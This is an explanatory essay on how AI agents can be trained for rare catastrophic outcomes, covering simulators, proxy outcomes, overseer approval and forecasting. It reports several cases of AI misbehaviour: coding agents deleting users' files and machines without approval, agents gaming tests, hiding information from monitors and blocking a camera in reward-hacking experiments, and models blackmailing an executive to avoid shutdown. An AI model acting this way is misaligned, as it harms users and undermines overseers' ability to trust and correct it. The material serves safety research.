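Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, OpenAI also used simulation to forecast its behavior. It took records of real coding work inside the company, cut each one off partway through, and had the new model continue. Another model simulated the computer by generating plausible responses to the agent's commands. OpenAI tested the realism by giving GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asking it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated record 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the simulation were perfect.

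The simulation predicted that, compared with GPT-5.5, Sol would more often do things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. Monitoring of real work inside OpenAI found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorized the deletion of three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When Sol couldn't find them, it picked three others, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. OpenAI said the absolute rate of such behavior was low and advised users to supervise long coding tasks.

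People outside the company reported similar losses within days of the July 2026 release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records a report by Matt Shumer, an AI investor, that Sol deleted most of the files in his Mac's home folder during a cleanup task. Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* describes a developer who lost a production database after the model chose to run destructive tests.

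OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of reports. On Mac and Linux computers, `$HOME` refers to the folder that holds a user's personal files. According to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, the model tried to point `$HOME` to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). A command meant to delete a temporary folder can therefore destroy years of work if `$HOME` still points to the user's files.

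According to Sottiaux, the deletions happened most often when users had given the agent full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no automatic review. By default, a sandbox keeps the agent from changing files outside the current project. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux's plans to change the model's instructions, steer users toward safer settings and add more safeguards to the software around the model. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that the eventual fix also included stricter checks on deletion commands and more reinforcement learning.

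These incidents show that training against a simulated user did not prevent every destructive mistake on real machines. They are weaker evidence that the trained behavior failed to transfer. OpenAI had rewarded the agent for leaving a user's conflicting edits alone, but the home folders were lost because of a confusion over a name. An agent that had perfectly learned to leave those edits alone could still have made that mistake. Sol had also not fully learned to do so, since it scored only 0.83 in the simulator.

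The training environment may also have hidden this mistake. A coding agent in training usually works in a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer that the developer throws away afterward. If the home folder there contains nothing of value, the command that was catastrophic on Shumer's Mac can delete it without lowering the agent's score, unless somebody has written a check for the deletion.

Nor can anyone calculate a failure rate from a handful of reports without knowing how often people used the model. Five deletions in 100,000 sessions would be one in 20,000, while five in 10 million would be one in 2 million. The fact that most losses occurred without a sandbox doesn't show that the model behaved more carefully inside one, either. A sandbox would have blocked the same command, and the user would have had nothing to report. (Whether models behave differently when they recognize a test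 is a separate question.)

The problem is not limited to one company or one kind of mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a similar loss involving an Anthropic model. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a loss caused by junctions, which are Windows folders that are really links to other folders. A simulator that covered only conflicting edits would not have prepared an agent for either loss.

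OpenAI survived these losses of users' files, so it could learn from them. It has since found GPT-6 Astra, a later model, significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic test environments. This is progress, but the evidence again comes from tests. At least one unconfirmed user report, lasertiger's *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, describes serious damage by GPT-6 Sol, another model of Astra's generation.

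### Castle Bravo

Simulation gaps do the most damage when the model leaves out a mechanism altogether. This happened with Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on March 1, 1954. Its designers had predicted an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died several months later.

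The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. About 40% was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it, and the tritium then takes part in the fusion reaction. The other 60% was lithium-7, which the designers treated as practically inert. But a sufficiently fast neutron can split lithium-7 as well:

$$^{7}\text{Li} + n \;\to\; {}^{4}\text{He} + {}^{3}\text{H} + n$$

The $^{3}\text{H}$ is tritium, so the supposedly inert part of the fuel supplied more of an ingredient the reaction needed. It also gave back a neutron. The additional fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel.

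No amount of computing would have corrected this, because every run would have given lithium-7 no role. Importance sampling would not have helped either, because it can make an event more frequent only if the simulator can produce that event. If the designers had varied every quantity in their calculation within its estimated margin of error and got predictions of 4 to 8 megatons, they would have felt more confident, but the true value would still have been almost twice their highest estimate.

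An agent trained in a faulty simulator is worse off than the bomb's designers, who had no reason to look for designs that exploited their error. Reinforcement learning tends to find such errors, as the Atari agent did with its Blocker. If the simulator wrongly treats one dangerous route in a thousand as safe, and that route is the fastest, training will tend to favor it.

### Narrowing the gap

Some gaps between a simulator and reality come from a known quantity with the wrong value. If a simulator's friction is too high, engineers can measure the real friction and correct the number. They can also train the agent across a wide range of values, so that the real one probably falls within it. This second method, called domain randomization, works well for quantities that the simulator already contains.

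Simulation sometimes helps with unknown mechanisms too. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), researchers at OpenAI trained a policy entirely in simulation while varying factors such as the cube's size and the friction of the fingers. The real hand could then cope with wearing a rubber glove, having two fingers tied together and a toy giraffe pushing at the cube, none of which had been in the simulator. Presumably their effects were similar enough to some combination of the simulated variations. Even so, the hand solved the hardest scrambles in only about 20% of attempts.

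The policy also had a memory, so it could adjust to how the cube was responding. Adjusting this way requires early signs of trouble that the agent can survive. A slipping cube is such a sign, and even dropping the cube only ends that attempt. The designers of Castle Bravo got no warning about lithium-7 during the explosion that they could have acted on.

Comparing several simulators can reveal an unknown mechanism if at least one of them includes it, because their predictions may then disagree. Wendl and colleagues' method relies on this kind of disagreement, which is common among networks trained on little data about a situation. But agreement between models is evidence only to the extent that their errors could have differed. Ten bomb calculations that all treated lithium-7 as inert would have agreed closely despite sharing that error.

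New observations of the real world are more useful, because reality includes every mechanism, even those nobody has thought of. If a car on a wet road keeps needing 10% more distance to stop than the simulator predicts, engineers know the simulator is missing something before they know what it is. A model trained on recordings may learn the effect without anyone identifying it. Both approaches require the mechanism to already have some visible effect in situations that people can survive.

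Engineers can look for such effects by testing the parts of a system separately. An experiment that exposed lithium-7 to fast neutrons could have revealed the missing reaction without an explosion. The same experiment with slow neutrons would have missed it, because they cannot split lithium-7, and the designers would still have believed it was inert. Tests of parts can also miss dangers that arise only when the parts work together. Scaling up gradually can reveal some of those dangers, but not a mechanism that does nothing until the system reaches a certain size.

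Containment limits what a mistake can destroy, but it does not close the simulation gap. A working sandbox that confines an agent to one folder protects the rest of the computer from confused names, misleading links and undiscovered errors. It does not protect the folder itself. Vaughan mentions an agent that decided its rewrite of a project was complete and deleted all of it, with the automatic reviewer's approval. A backup would have made the project recoverable. After Castle Bravo, the United States made the danger zone several times larger for the remaining tests in the series, which reduced the harm an unexpectedly large explosion could do, whatever its cause.

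## Can an earlier, observable result stand in for the final outcome?

The restaurant owner whose cook earned good tips for undercooked chicken can score the cook on the chicken's temperature instead, without having to simulate digestion. A thermometer gives a reading within seconds, and that reading is a proxy for whether customers will fall ill.

Replacing the final outcome with a proxy changes only the reward that the learning algorithm receives. Training shifts the policy toward whatever improves the proxy. If the proxy is the temperature of cooked chicken, the policy can have as many scored attempts as it needs, because chicken that reads too cold can go back in the oven. Whether customers stay healthy depends on how well the temperature reading predicts illness, which training never tests.

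### When a proxy is good enough

A proxy can correlate with the final outcome and still mislead. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, rely on a stricter condition, which Ross Prentice proposed for medical trials in 1989:

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

Here $W$ is the action, such as giving someone job training, and $Y$ is the final outcome. $S$ is the proxy or proxies, and $X$ is what we knew about the person beforehand. The condition is that once we know $S$ and $X$, knowing $W$ gives us no more information about $Y$.

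A thermometer reading comes close to meeting this condition. If two chickens have reached 75°C, it hardly matters which cook roasted them. But if one cook also chops salad on the board where the raw chicken lay, customers can fall ill from the salad, so knowing who cooked helps predict illness even when the thermometer readings are the same.

The condition can fail even if the action affects the outcome only through the proxy. Suppose people who love an online service use it heavily and stay for years, so heavy use predicts loyalty. The company then adds notifications that make everyone use the service more, but the extra use wears people out, so the proxy rises while more customers leave. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) discusses this "surrogate paradox" and traces it to hidden factors (here, love of the service)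 that influence both the proxy and the outcome.

Since the final outcome of a new program is years away, Athey and colleagues use older records to estimate the link between proxy and outcome. They calculate a surrogate index, the average final outcome among people with given proxy results and backgrounds. In a made-up example, smaller classes raise pupils' math scores by 4 points and their reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra point in math was associated with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 1 percentage point higher. The predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

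This calculation also assumes comparability, meaning that the link in the older records still holds for the people in the new program. The World Bank blog Development Impact gives an example where we might doubt it: measuring the short-term effects of job training in Guatemala, then using records from Mexico to predict the long-term ones. (The experiment itself must also compare like with like, for example by assigning people to the program at random.)

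### Six quarters in place of nine years

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a California program whose long-term effect they already knew. GAIN helped welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. A randomized trial in Riverside had 4,405 people in the program and 1,040 in a control group. Over the next nine years, the program raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points.

The researchers set aside Riverside's later results and built the index from 13,725 people in three other places, ignoring who had been in the program there. They compared it with a naive estimate, which assumes that the effect so far will last. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how technology companies handle the same problem, calls that an "autosurrogate". The table shows both estimates in percentage points.

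| Quarters of data | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

With six quarters of data, the index was only 0.3 points below the true effect. The naive estimate was nearly twice the true effect, because much of the early gain later faded.

But after a single quarter, the index was less than a fifth of the true effect. A researcher with only the early data could not have known that one quarter was too few and six were enough. Athey and colleagues could tell because they had the nine-year results. Among Riverside people with the same first-quarter record and background, later employment was 5.2 points higher for those in the program, so the surrogate condition clearly failed. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

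The comparability assumption failed its test at six quarters. Employment in Riverside was about 1.1 percentage points lower than among similar people elsewhere, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The index still came close, so a proxy can apparently be useful even when its assumptions are modestly violated.

Athey and colleagues prove that without the final outcome, the assumptions have "no testable implications", meaning that any data a researcher could collect would be consistent with them. If we drop the surrogate condition, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect on employment between −18.6 and +12.4 points. This range is finite only because each person is either employed or not in a given quarter. If the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data can't rule out any effect. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a proxy for a catastrophe, where the loss may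 have no practical limit.

### Fewer near misses, more crashes

Near misses are an obvious proxy for crashes because they are far more common. Disengagements, in which a self-driving car hands control to its safety driver, are a similar signal. Liu and Feng put the disengagement rate at about 2 per 100,000 miles, based on California's 2021 figures. At that rate, a company would see about 2,000 disengagements in the distance over which human drivers cause one death.

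Suppose policy A has 100 near misses per million trips, and 1 in 1,000 of them becomes a crash. Policy B has 50 near misses per million trips, and 1 in 100 becomes a crash. The crash rates per million trips are

$$A: \; 100 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 0.1 \qquad\qquad B: \; 50 \times \frac{1}{100} = 0.5$$

Training that penalizes near misses will select B, which crashes five times as often. After a million trips with each policy, the engineer would see roughly 100 near misses from A and 50 from B, a difference far too large to be chance. There is a 55% chance that neither policy would have crashed. More trips would at first only make the engineer more confident in the wrong policy. The engineer would need about 20 million trips with each policy to expect 2 crashes from A and 10 from B.

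This proxy breaks the surrogate condition because, for a given number of near misses, the chance of a crash still depends heavily on which policy was driving. A better proxy might fix this. Suppose only high-speed near misses become crashes, and 1 in 50 of them does. If 5 of A's near misses and 25 of B's are at high speed, counting only those gives the correct ratio of one to five. The engineer could use physics to decide to count high-speed near misses separately, but would need crash data to learn that 1 in 50 of them becomes a crash under both policies.

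Training can also spoil a proxy that used to work. Human drivers usually slow down when they pass close to another car. If the program counts a near miss when two cars come within a meter of each other, an agent can learn to pass at 1.1 meters without slowing down. Its record would have no near misses, but the link between distance and danger came from drivers who usually slowed down. Athey and colleagues describe the same problem in advertising. Clicks may predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait can attract clicks from people who have no interest in the product. They suggest also measuring how long visitors stay on the website, which would probably reduce the error but not remove it.

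### Labeling a catastrophe that never happens

A person's judgment can serve as a proxy too. An overseer reads a record of what an agent observed and what it proposed to do, and labels the proposal catastrophic or acceptable without anyone having to carry it out. If the record shows a car accelerating to 65 miles an hour on a residential street with a pedestrian ahead, the overseer can label it catastrophic at once, and training can penalize the agent as if the crash had happened.

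The overseer judges the decision as well as the result. A record counts as catastrophic only if the agent chose badly in a situation it could realistically have faced. Otherwise no agent could pass, because someone could invent a situation in which every choice ends in disaster.

In principle, a program could run the agent through every possible situation before letting it act. Whenever the overseer labeled a record catastrophic, the program would add that record to the training data with a penalty and start again. But there can be too many situations to run through. If the environment can respond in 10 ways at each of 50 steps, there are $10^{50}$ possible sequences.

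A second program, the adversary, can search more cleverly. It plays the part of the environment and earns a reward whenever it leads the agent into a record that the overseer labels catastrophic. The agent trains on each such record and gets a real episode only after the adversary has lost a set number of games in a row. The hope is that the adversary, because it is trained to cause catastrophes, will cause them more reliably than real-world conditions would. But if the adversary never generates icy roads, it will lose every game to a car that can't drive on ice.

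The search also depends on what the overseer can recognize. A reviewer who shared the Castle Bravo designers' belief that lithium-7 was inert would have labeled their bomb acceptable, however many versions the adversary produced. For systems that plan better than people, the overseer could be a team of people and AI systems, if the team understands the plans better than the agent that made them does.

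### Rewarding a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, present a training method in which the overseer's forecast becomes part of the reward. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent learns to maximize its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. A MONA agent, in state $s$, learns to choose the action $a$ that maximizes only

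$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. No later reward flows back to the action.

The earlier gamble earns 1 point but carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million. With this method, the agent learns to decline it without a disaster having to occur. An overseer who knows the odds deducts the expected loss of 10 points each time the agent accepts, so every accepted gamble scores −9. The forecast can also cover outcomes that occur after the episode ends. But if the overseer wrongly believes the odds are one in 100 million, the deduction is only 0.1 and the agent learns to accept.

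Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for a somewhat different problem, multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several steps to get a high score in a way its designers would not want. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tests, using the same rewards for both methods.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct test cases, but not for thorough ones. The ordinary agent learned to write test cases that were correct but very easy to pass, such as a set with the same answer every time. Its code scored well on these and badly on hidden, high-quality tests. The MONA agent scored lower on its own test cases but wrote better code. Its choice of test cases was not rewarded for the later coding score, so training did not push it to make them easy.

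In another test, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern, and a program that checked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions.

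In the remaining test, a small grid world, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while monitored by a camera. An agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, using the original team's published data, that an ordinary agent cheated this way 91.5% of the time. A MONA agent with ideal approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

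Heath then replaced the ideal approval with approval from a trained model, which is closer to what a real project would have. The best agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, mostly because it failed to do the task at all. This result may be weak evidence about learned overseers in general, because Heath trained the agent for about 1,500 steps, while the original team trained theirs for about a million.

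### The limits of the overseer's foresight

The overseer must not base approval on what actually happens after the agent's action. Farquhar and colleagues came close to doing this in the loan test when they let a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy picked up the hint and made more profitable decisions. Keeping outcomes out of the approval prevents this, but then nothing in training corrects an overseer whose forecasts are wrong.

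Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA agent will be optimal if the overseer's approval of each action equals that action's true long-run value under the best possible policy. If the approval instead equals the true value of taking the action and then letting an expert continue, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. These results are useful for tasks where someone can estimate such values, but the overseer lacks a correct value for an outcome that nobody has ever observed.

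Forecasts can be too low as well as too high. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, known as "Move 37", that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a MONA agent could have learned it, because human overseers would not have approved of it. They accept this loss in exchange for ruling out harmful plans that overseers don't understand. An agent gains nothing by learning a plan whose benefits the overseer can't see, but a plan with obvious benefits and a hidden fatal flaw still gets a high score.

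The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer by making a single action look better than it is. MONA removes only the incentive to set up a deception over many steps.

### Paying forecasters when no answer will come

An overseer can ask other people for better forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets and whole research projects, which are practical because training doesn't have to happen in real time. But forecasting contests normally pay people for being right, and no one can do that if the answer will come too late or not at all.

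*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. The organizer divides people with good track records into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median.

Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful research. Once everyone has settled on a number, nobody gains by changing it alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful research, their best chance of matching her is to do it too. This works only if people who research the question carefully expect to reach the same answer.

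To test this, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions about things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for being close to the actual outcome, and another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. A control group knew nobody would score its answers. The table shows median errors relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower is better.

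| Scoring | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| By the panel's forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| By the actual outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |

On the main measure, paying people to predict the panel worked as well as paying them to predict the outcome. On the other measure, it produced about two-thirds as much improvement. So the method motivates people to think harder about questions they can research.

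This is much weaker evidence about unprecedented events. The superforecasters were good at the kind of question tested, so anyone who tried to match them was also aiming near the truth. If a whole panel shares a mistake, the method rewards everyone who repeats it. It can also discourage a forecaster who has noticed something important. Karger and colleagues point out that if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. If each has a 0.1% chance, however, the whole team would miss it 95% of the time, and a forecaster who answered honestly would probably lose the prize.

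### Checking a proxy without the final outcome

Researchers normally validate a proxy by waiting for the final outcome and comparing the two. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used early data to predict customers' revenue over 18 months, then compared the predictions with what the customers actually spent. After the first month of data, effect estimates based on the predictions were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy that maximized only the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. When an outcome destroys the learner or happens only once, this comparison is either impossible or too late to be useful.

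Athey and colleagues suggest partially checking the index by testing it on intermediate outcomes, such as whether six quarters of data predict employment in the third year. An engineer could similarly check whether fewer near misses go with fewer dented bumpers, and then with fewer injuries. Each success makes it more plausible that fewer near misses also go with fewer deaths, although this could still be false.

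They also want researchers to build a public "library" of indices that have predicted long-term results in several places. The library would help with job training, where many cities run similar programs, and with car crashes, but it can't include an entry for an event that has never happened.

An engineer can test human overseers by giving them records of real accidents with the endings removed. If the overseers recognize the danger in 95 out of 100, they are probably good at spotting mechanisms that have caused accidents before. Track records help less in deciding whose forecasts of unprecedented events to believe. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, participants' accuracy on 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought the long-term disasters were.

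We can also limit how wrong a proxy can be. If an action can change the final outcome by at most $c$ through routes that bypass the proxy, then in a randomized experiment with comparable records, the true effect lies within $c$ of the index. $c$ can't be estimated from the data, so someone has to look for those routes and estimate how much harm each could do. This is fairly easy for the restaurant because people already know how food poisoning spreads, so the owner can notice raw chicken on the salad board before anyone falls ill.

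## Does skill learned on survivable tasks carry over to a task that allows one attempt?

Most people who know how food poisoning spreads learned it by reading about it or hearing it from someone else, without making anyone sick. A person facing a task that allows only one attempt can usually draw on descriptions like these and on practice at other tasks, and may do quite well. A learner that relies on either is generalizing, because its behavior has never been scored on the outcome at stake.

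### Reading the odds

People treat a rare danger differently depending on whether they read about it or learn about it by sampling. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Israel choices between two options that paid or cost small amounts of real money. Half the students read the possible results and their odds. The others pressed a button for each option as often as they liked to see what came up, then chose one for real.

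One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss is slightly better. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points in how often they chose the better option.

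The samplers stopped early, typically after 15 presses, or about seven per button. A loss with a 10% chance of occurring on each press has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven presses. All 12 students who saw the loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least that often. Recent presses also influenced choices more than earlier ones, which tends to reduce the influence of a rare event even after someone has seen it.

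The readers made mistakes too. They chose as if rare events were more likely than stated, and in two of the six problems the samplers picked the better option more often than the readers did.

Researchers later disagreed about why people underweight rare events. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that the cause was sampling error, since small samples tend to contain too few rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error does not explain all of the underweighting. Under either explanation, a learner that has never encountered a disaster is fully subject to sampling error.

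Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure, while a parent can learn the figure from a website in seconds. But that figure exists only because somebody counted seizures among a very large number of children. If an event has never happened, a description of it can only be based on what someone has inferred from other evidence.

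### Consequences learned from text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and each update makes the words that came next more probable. An accident report can therefore change the model even if the model has never caused an accident. The score depends on how well the model predicted the report's wording, not on the damage the accident did.

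A model that can repeat a fact might still not act on it. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues tested this in *Taken out of context* (2023) by training models on descriptions of invented chatbots. For example, the training text described a chatbot called Pangolin as answering in German but included no examples of its answers. When the researchers later prompted a model as Pangolin and asked it a question in English, it could answer in German. This worked only if the training text gave the description in many different wordings, and it worked better in larger models.

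In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. No sentence in the training text identified the city, but the model could afterward name it as Paris and answer questions about it. The researchers called this ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models.

Descriptions can also change how a model behaves when it has a chance to cheat. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote documents that described Claude as prone to exploiting flaws in its scoring but contained no demonstrations. Models trained on these documents exploited such flaws more often, and training on documents that described the opposite tendency could reduce the behavior.

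Anthropic now thinks something similar happened by accident. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company believes Claude's blackmail attempts in tests originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The company also says it has completely removed the behavior from newer models. Anthropic is explaining its own model's behavior without a controlled comparison, but its explanation fits the experiments with invented documents.

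A model can therefore learn a response to an outcome it has never encountered in training. The response may be bad, because predicting text teaches a model what tends to follow in writing, whether or not doing it would be good.

A model may also fail to use what it has read when it matters. The coding model that deleted users' home folders had presumably read thousands of warnings about deletion commands. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Newer models are far more capable, but the difficulty is relevant to accidents because a report usually starts from the disaster and works back to the mistake, while an agent has to recognize the mistake before the disaster happens.

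### Questions that resolve only once

Forecasting is probably the best available test of skill at unrepeated events. For example, the question of whether a certain company will file for a stock listing by March 15 is settled only once. But there are thousands of similar questions every year, so a forecaster can build a long record without any question repeating.

Training on such questions needs a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. A common one is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's true chance is $q$, the average score is

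$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can change only the first term, which is smallest when $p$ equals $q$. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". If the true chance is 20%, a forecast of 20% scores 0.16 on average, a forecast of zero scores 0.20, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster therefore gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

To train a model this way, a developer collects questions that resolved after the model's training text ends, so the model cannot have read the answers. The model writes out its reasoning and a probability, and receives a higher reward for a better Brier score. This is direct reinforcement, but it strengthens ways of reasoning that work across many questions, since each question has only one outcome.

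In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a fairly small model on about 110,000 forecasting questions, most of them generated by a program, using each question once. On questions held back from training, the average of seven of its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.193, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. That matched o1, a leading OpenAI model of the time. The smaller model's probabilities were also better calibrated than o1's. For example, events it gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time.

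AI systems have improved a great deal since. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
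| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. Four of the professionals still scored higher than every individual bot.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest open to both people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) shows a bot in first place on August 20 and AI systems in five of the top ten places. AI systems, which had never won the contest before, finished in the top two places, according to an AFP report in October.

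A third comparison is harder to interpret. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on that benchmark. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that none of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions had beaten the price, and that 442 had done worse. A system could therefore have done well on those questions by copying the price, without knowing much about the events.

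Even with that caveat, these results are strong evidence that a learner can become skilled at one-time events by practicing on enough other events of the same general kind.

### When no similar question has resolved

A question about an unprecedented disaster may have no similar questions with known answers, but some forecasting skill should still carry over. A forecaster who has learned that official deadlines usually slip, or that dramatic changes are rarer than they seem from the news, can apply this to any topic. They can also divide a new event into familiar parts. For example, nobody has seen an accident in a reactor of a new design, but there are many records of stuck valves and tired operators.

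The record provides much less evidence about whether a forecaster can judge very small probabilities. Suppose each of a large group of disasters has a true chance of one in 1,000. Anna says one in 1,000 every time, and Bob says one in a million. Anna's Brier score is better by only about a millionth per question on average. That difference adds up to about 0.11 over 110,000 questions, while a single forecast of 90% for something that doesn't happen adds 0.81 to a forecaster's total. Training on the Brier score would barely move a model from Bob's answer toward Anna's.

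A logarithmic score, which is also proper, separates Anna and Bob much better. Each forecaster's penalty is $-\ln$ of the probability they gave to what happened. When a disaster occurs, Bob's penalty is 13.8 and Anna's is 6.9. On average, Bob's penalty is higher by about 0.006 per question, roughly 6,000 times the difference in Brier scores. But the logarithmic score favors Anna only if a disaster happens. Over 1,000 questions there is a 37% chance that none does, and Bob then has the better record under either rule.

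Forecasting skill is still useful for questions about unprecedented disasters. But when one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 10%, we can't use a good record on ordinary questions to decide which to trust. The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity had this problem.

### The coin at the end of the level

A forecaster only has to be right, but an agent also has to use its abilities as its developers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right end of the level.

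When the researchers then moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not have favored either goal. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

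Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is encouraging because a small number of the right examples can separate two goals that otherwise look the same. But the engineer has to know which two goals to separate and be able to create a case where they differ. When a task allows only one attempt, that attempt may be the first case where the goals differ.

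Unwanted behavior can also spread when the reward is wrong. In November 2025, Anthropic published a paper on a model trained in real coding environments where it could pass tests by cheating. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but some of the bad behavior remained when it worked as an agent.

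The spread from cheating to other misbehavior seems to have depended on what cheating meant in context. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it continued to cheat but was much less likely to misbehave in other ways. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agents received reward only for something the designers wanted. In both cases, an engineer could not have predicted from the training scores what the policy would do elsewhere.

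Language models have continued to fail in new situations after improving on old ones. In a 2026 follow-up to its blackmail experiments, Anthropic reports substantial progress on the original tests, but also describes agents in simulated deployments altering records, hiding a code change, mislabeling a transcript and coaching a human who was acting on the agent's behalf. A good result on the original tests may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will behave in different situations.

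### When a situation looks real

A policy can also behave differently on the real attempt because something distinguishes it from practice. Anthropic's original 2025 blackmail study placed models in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model working with company email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and found information it could use to blackmail him.

In one version of the experiment, Anthropic told Claude to assess, before acting, whether the situation was a test or real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was a test. At the time, Anthropic had seen no evidence of such behavior in real use.

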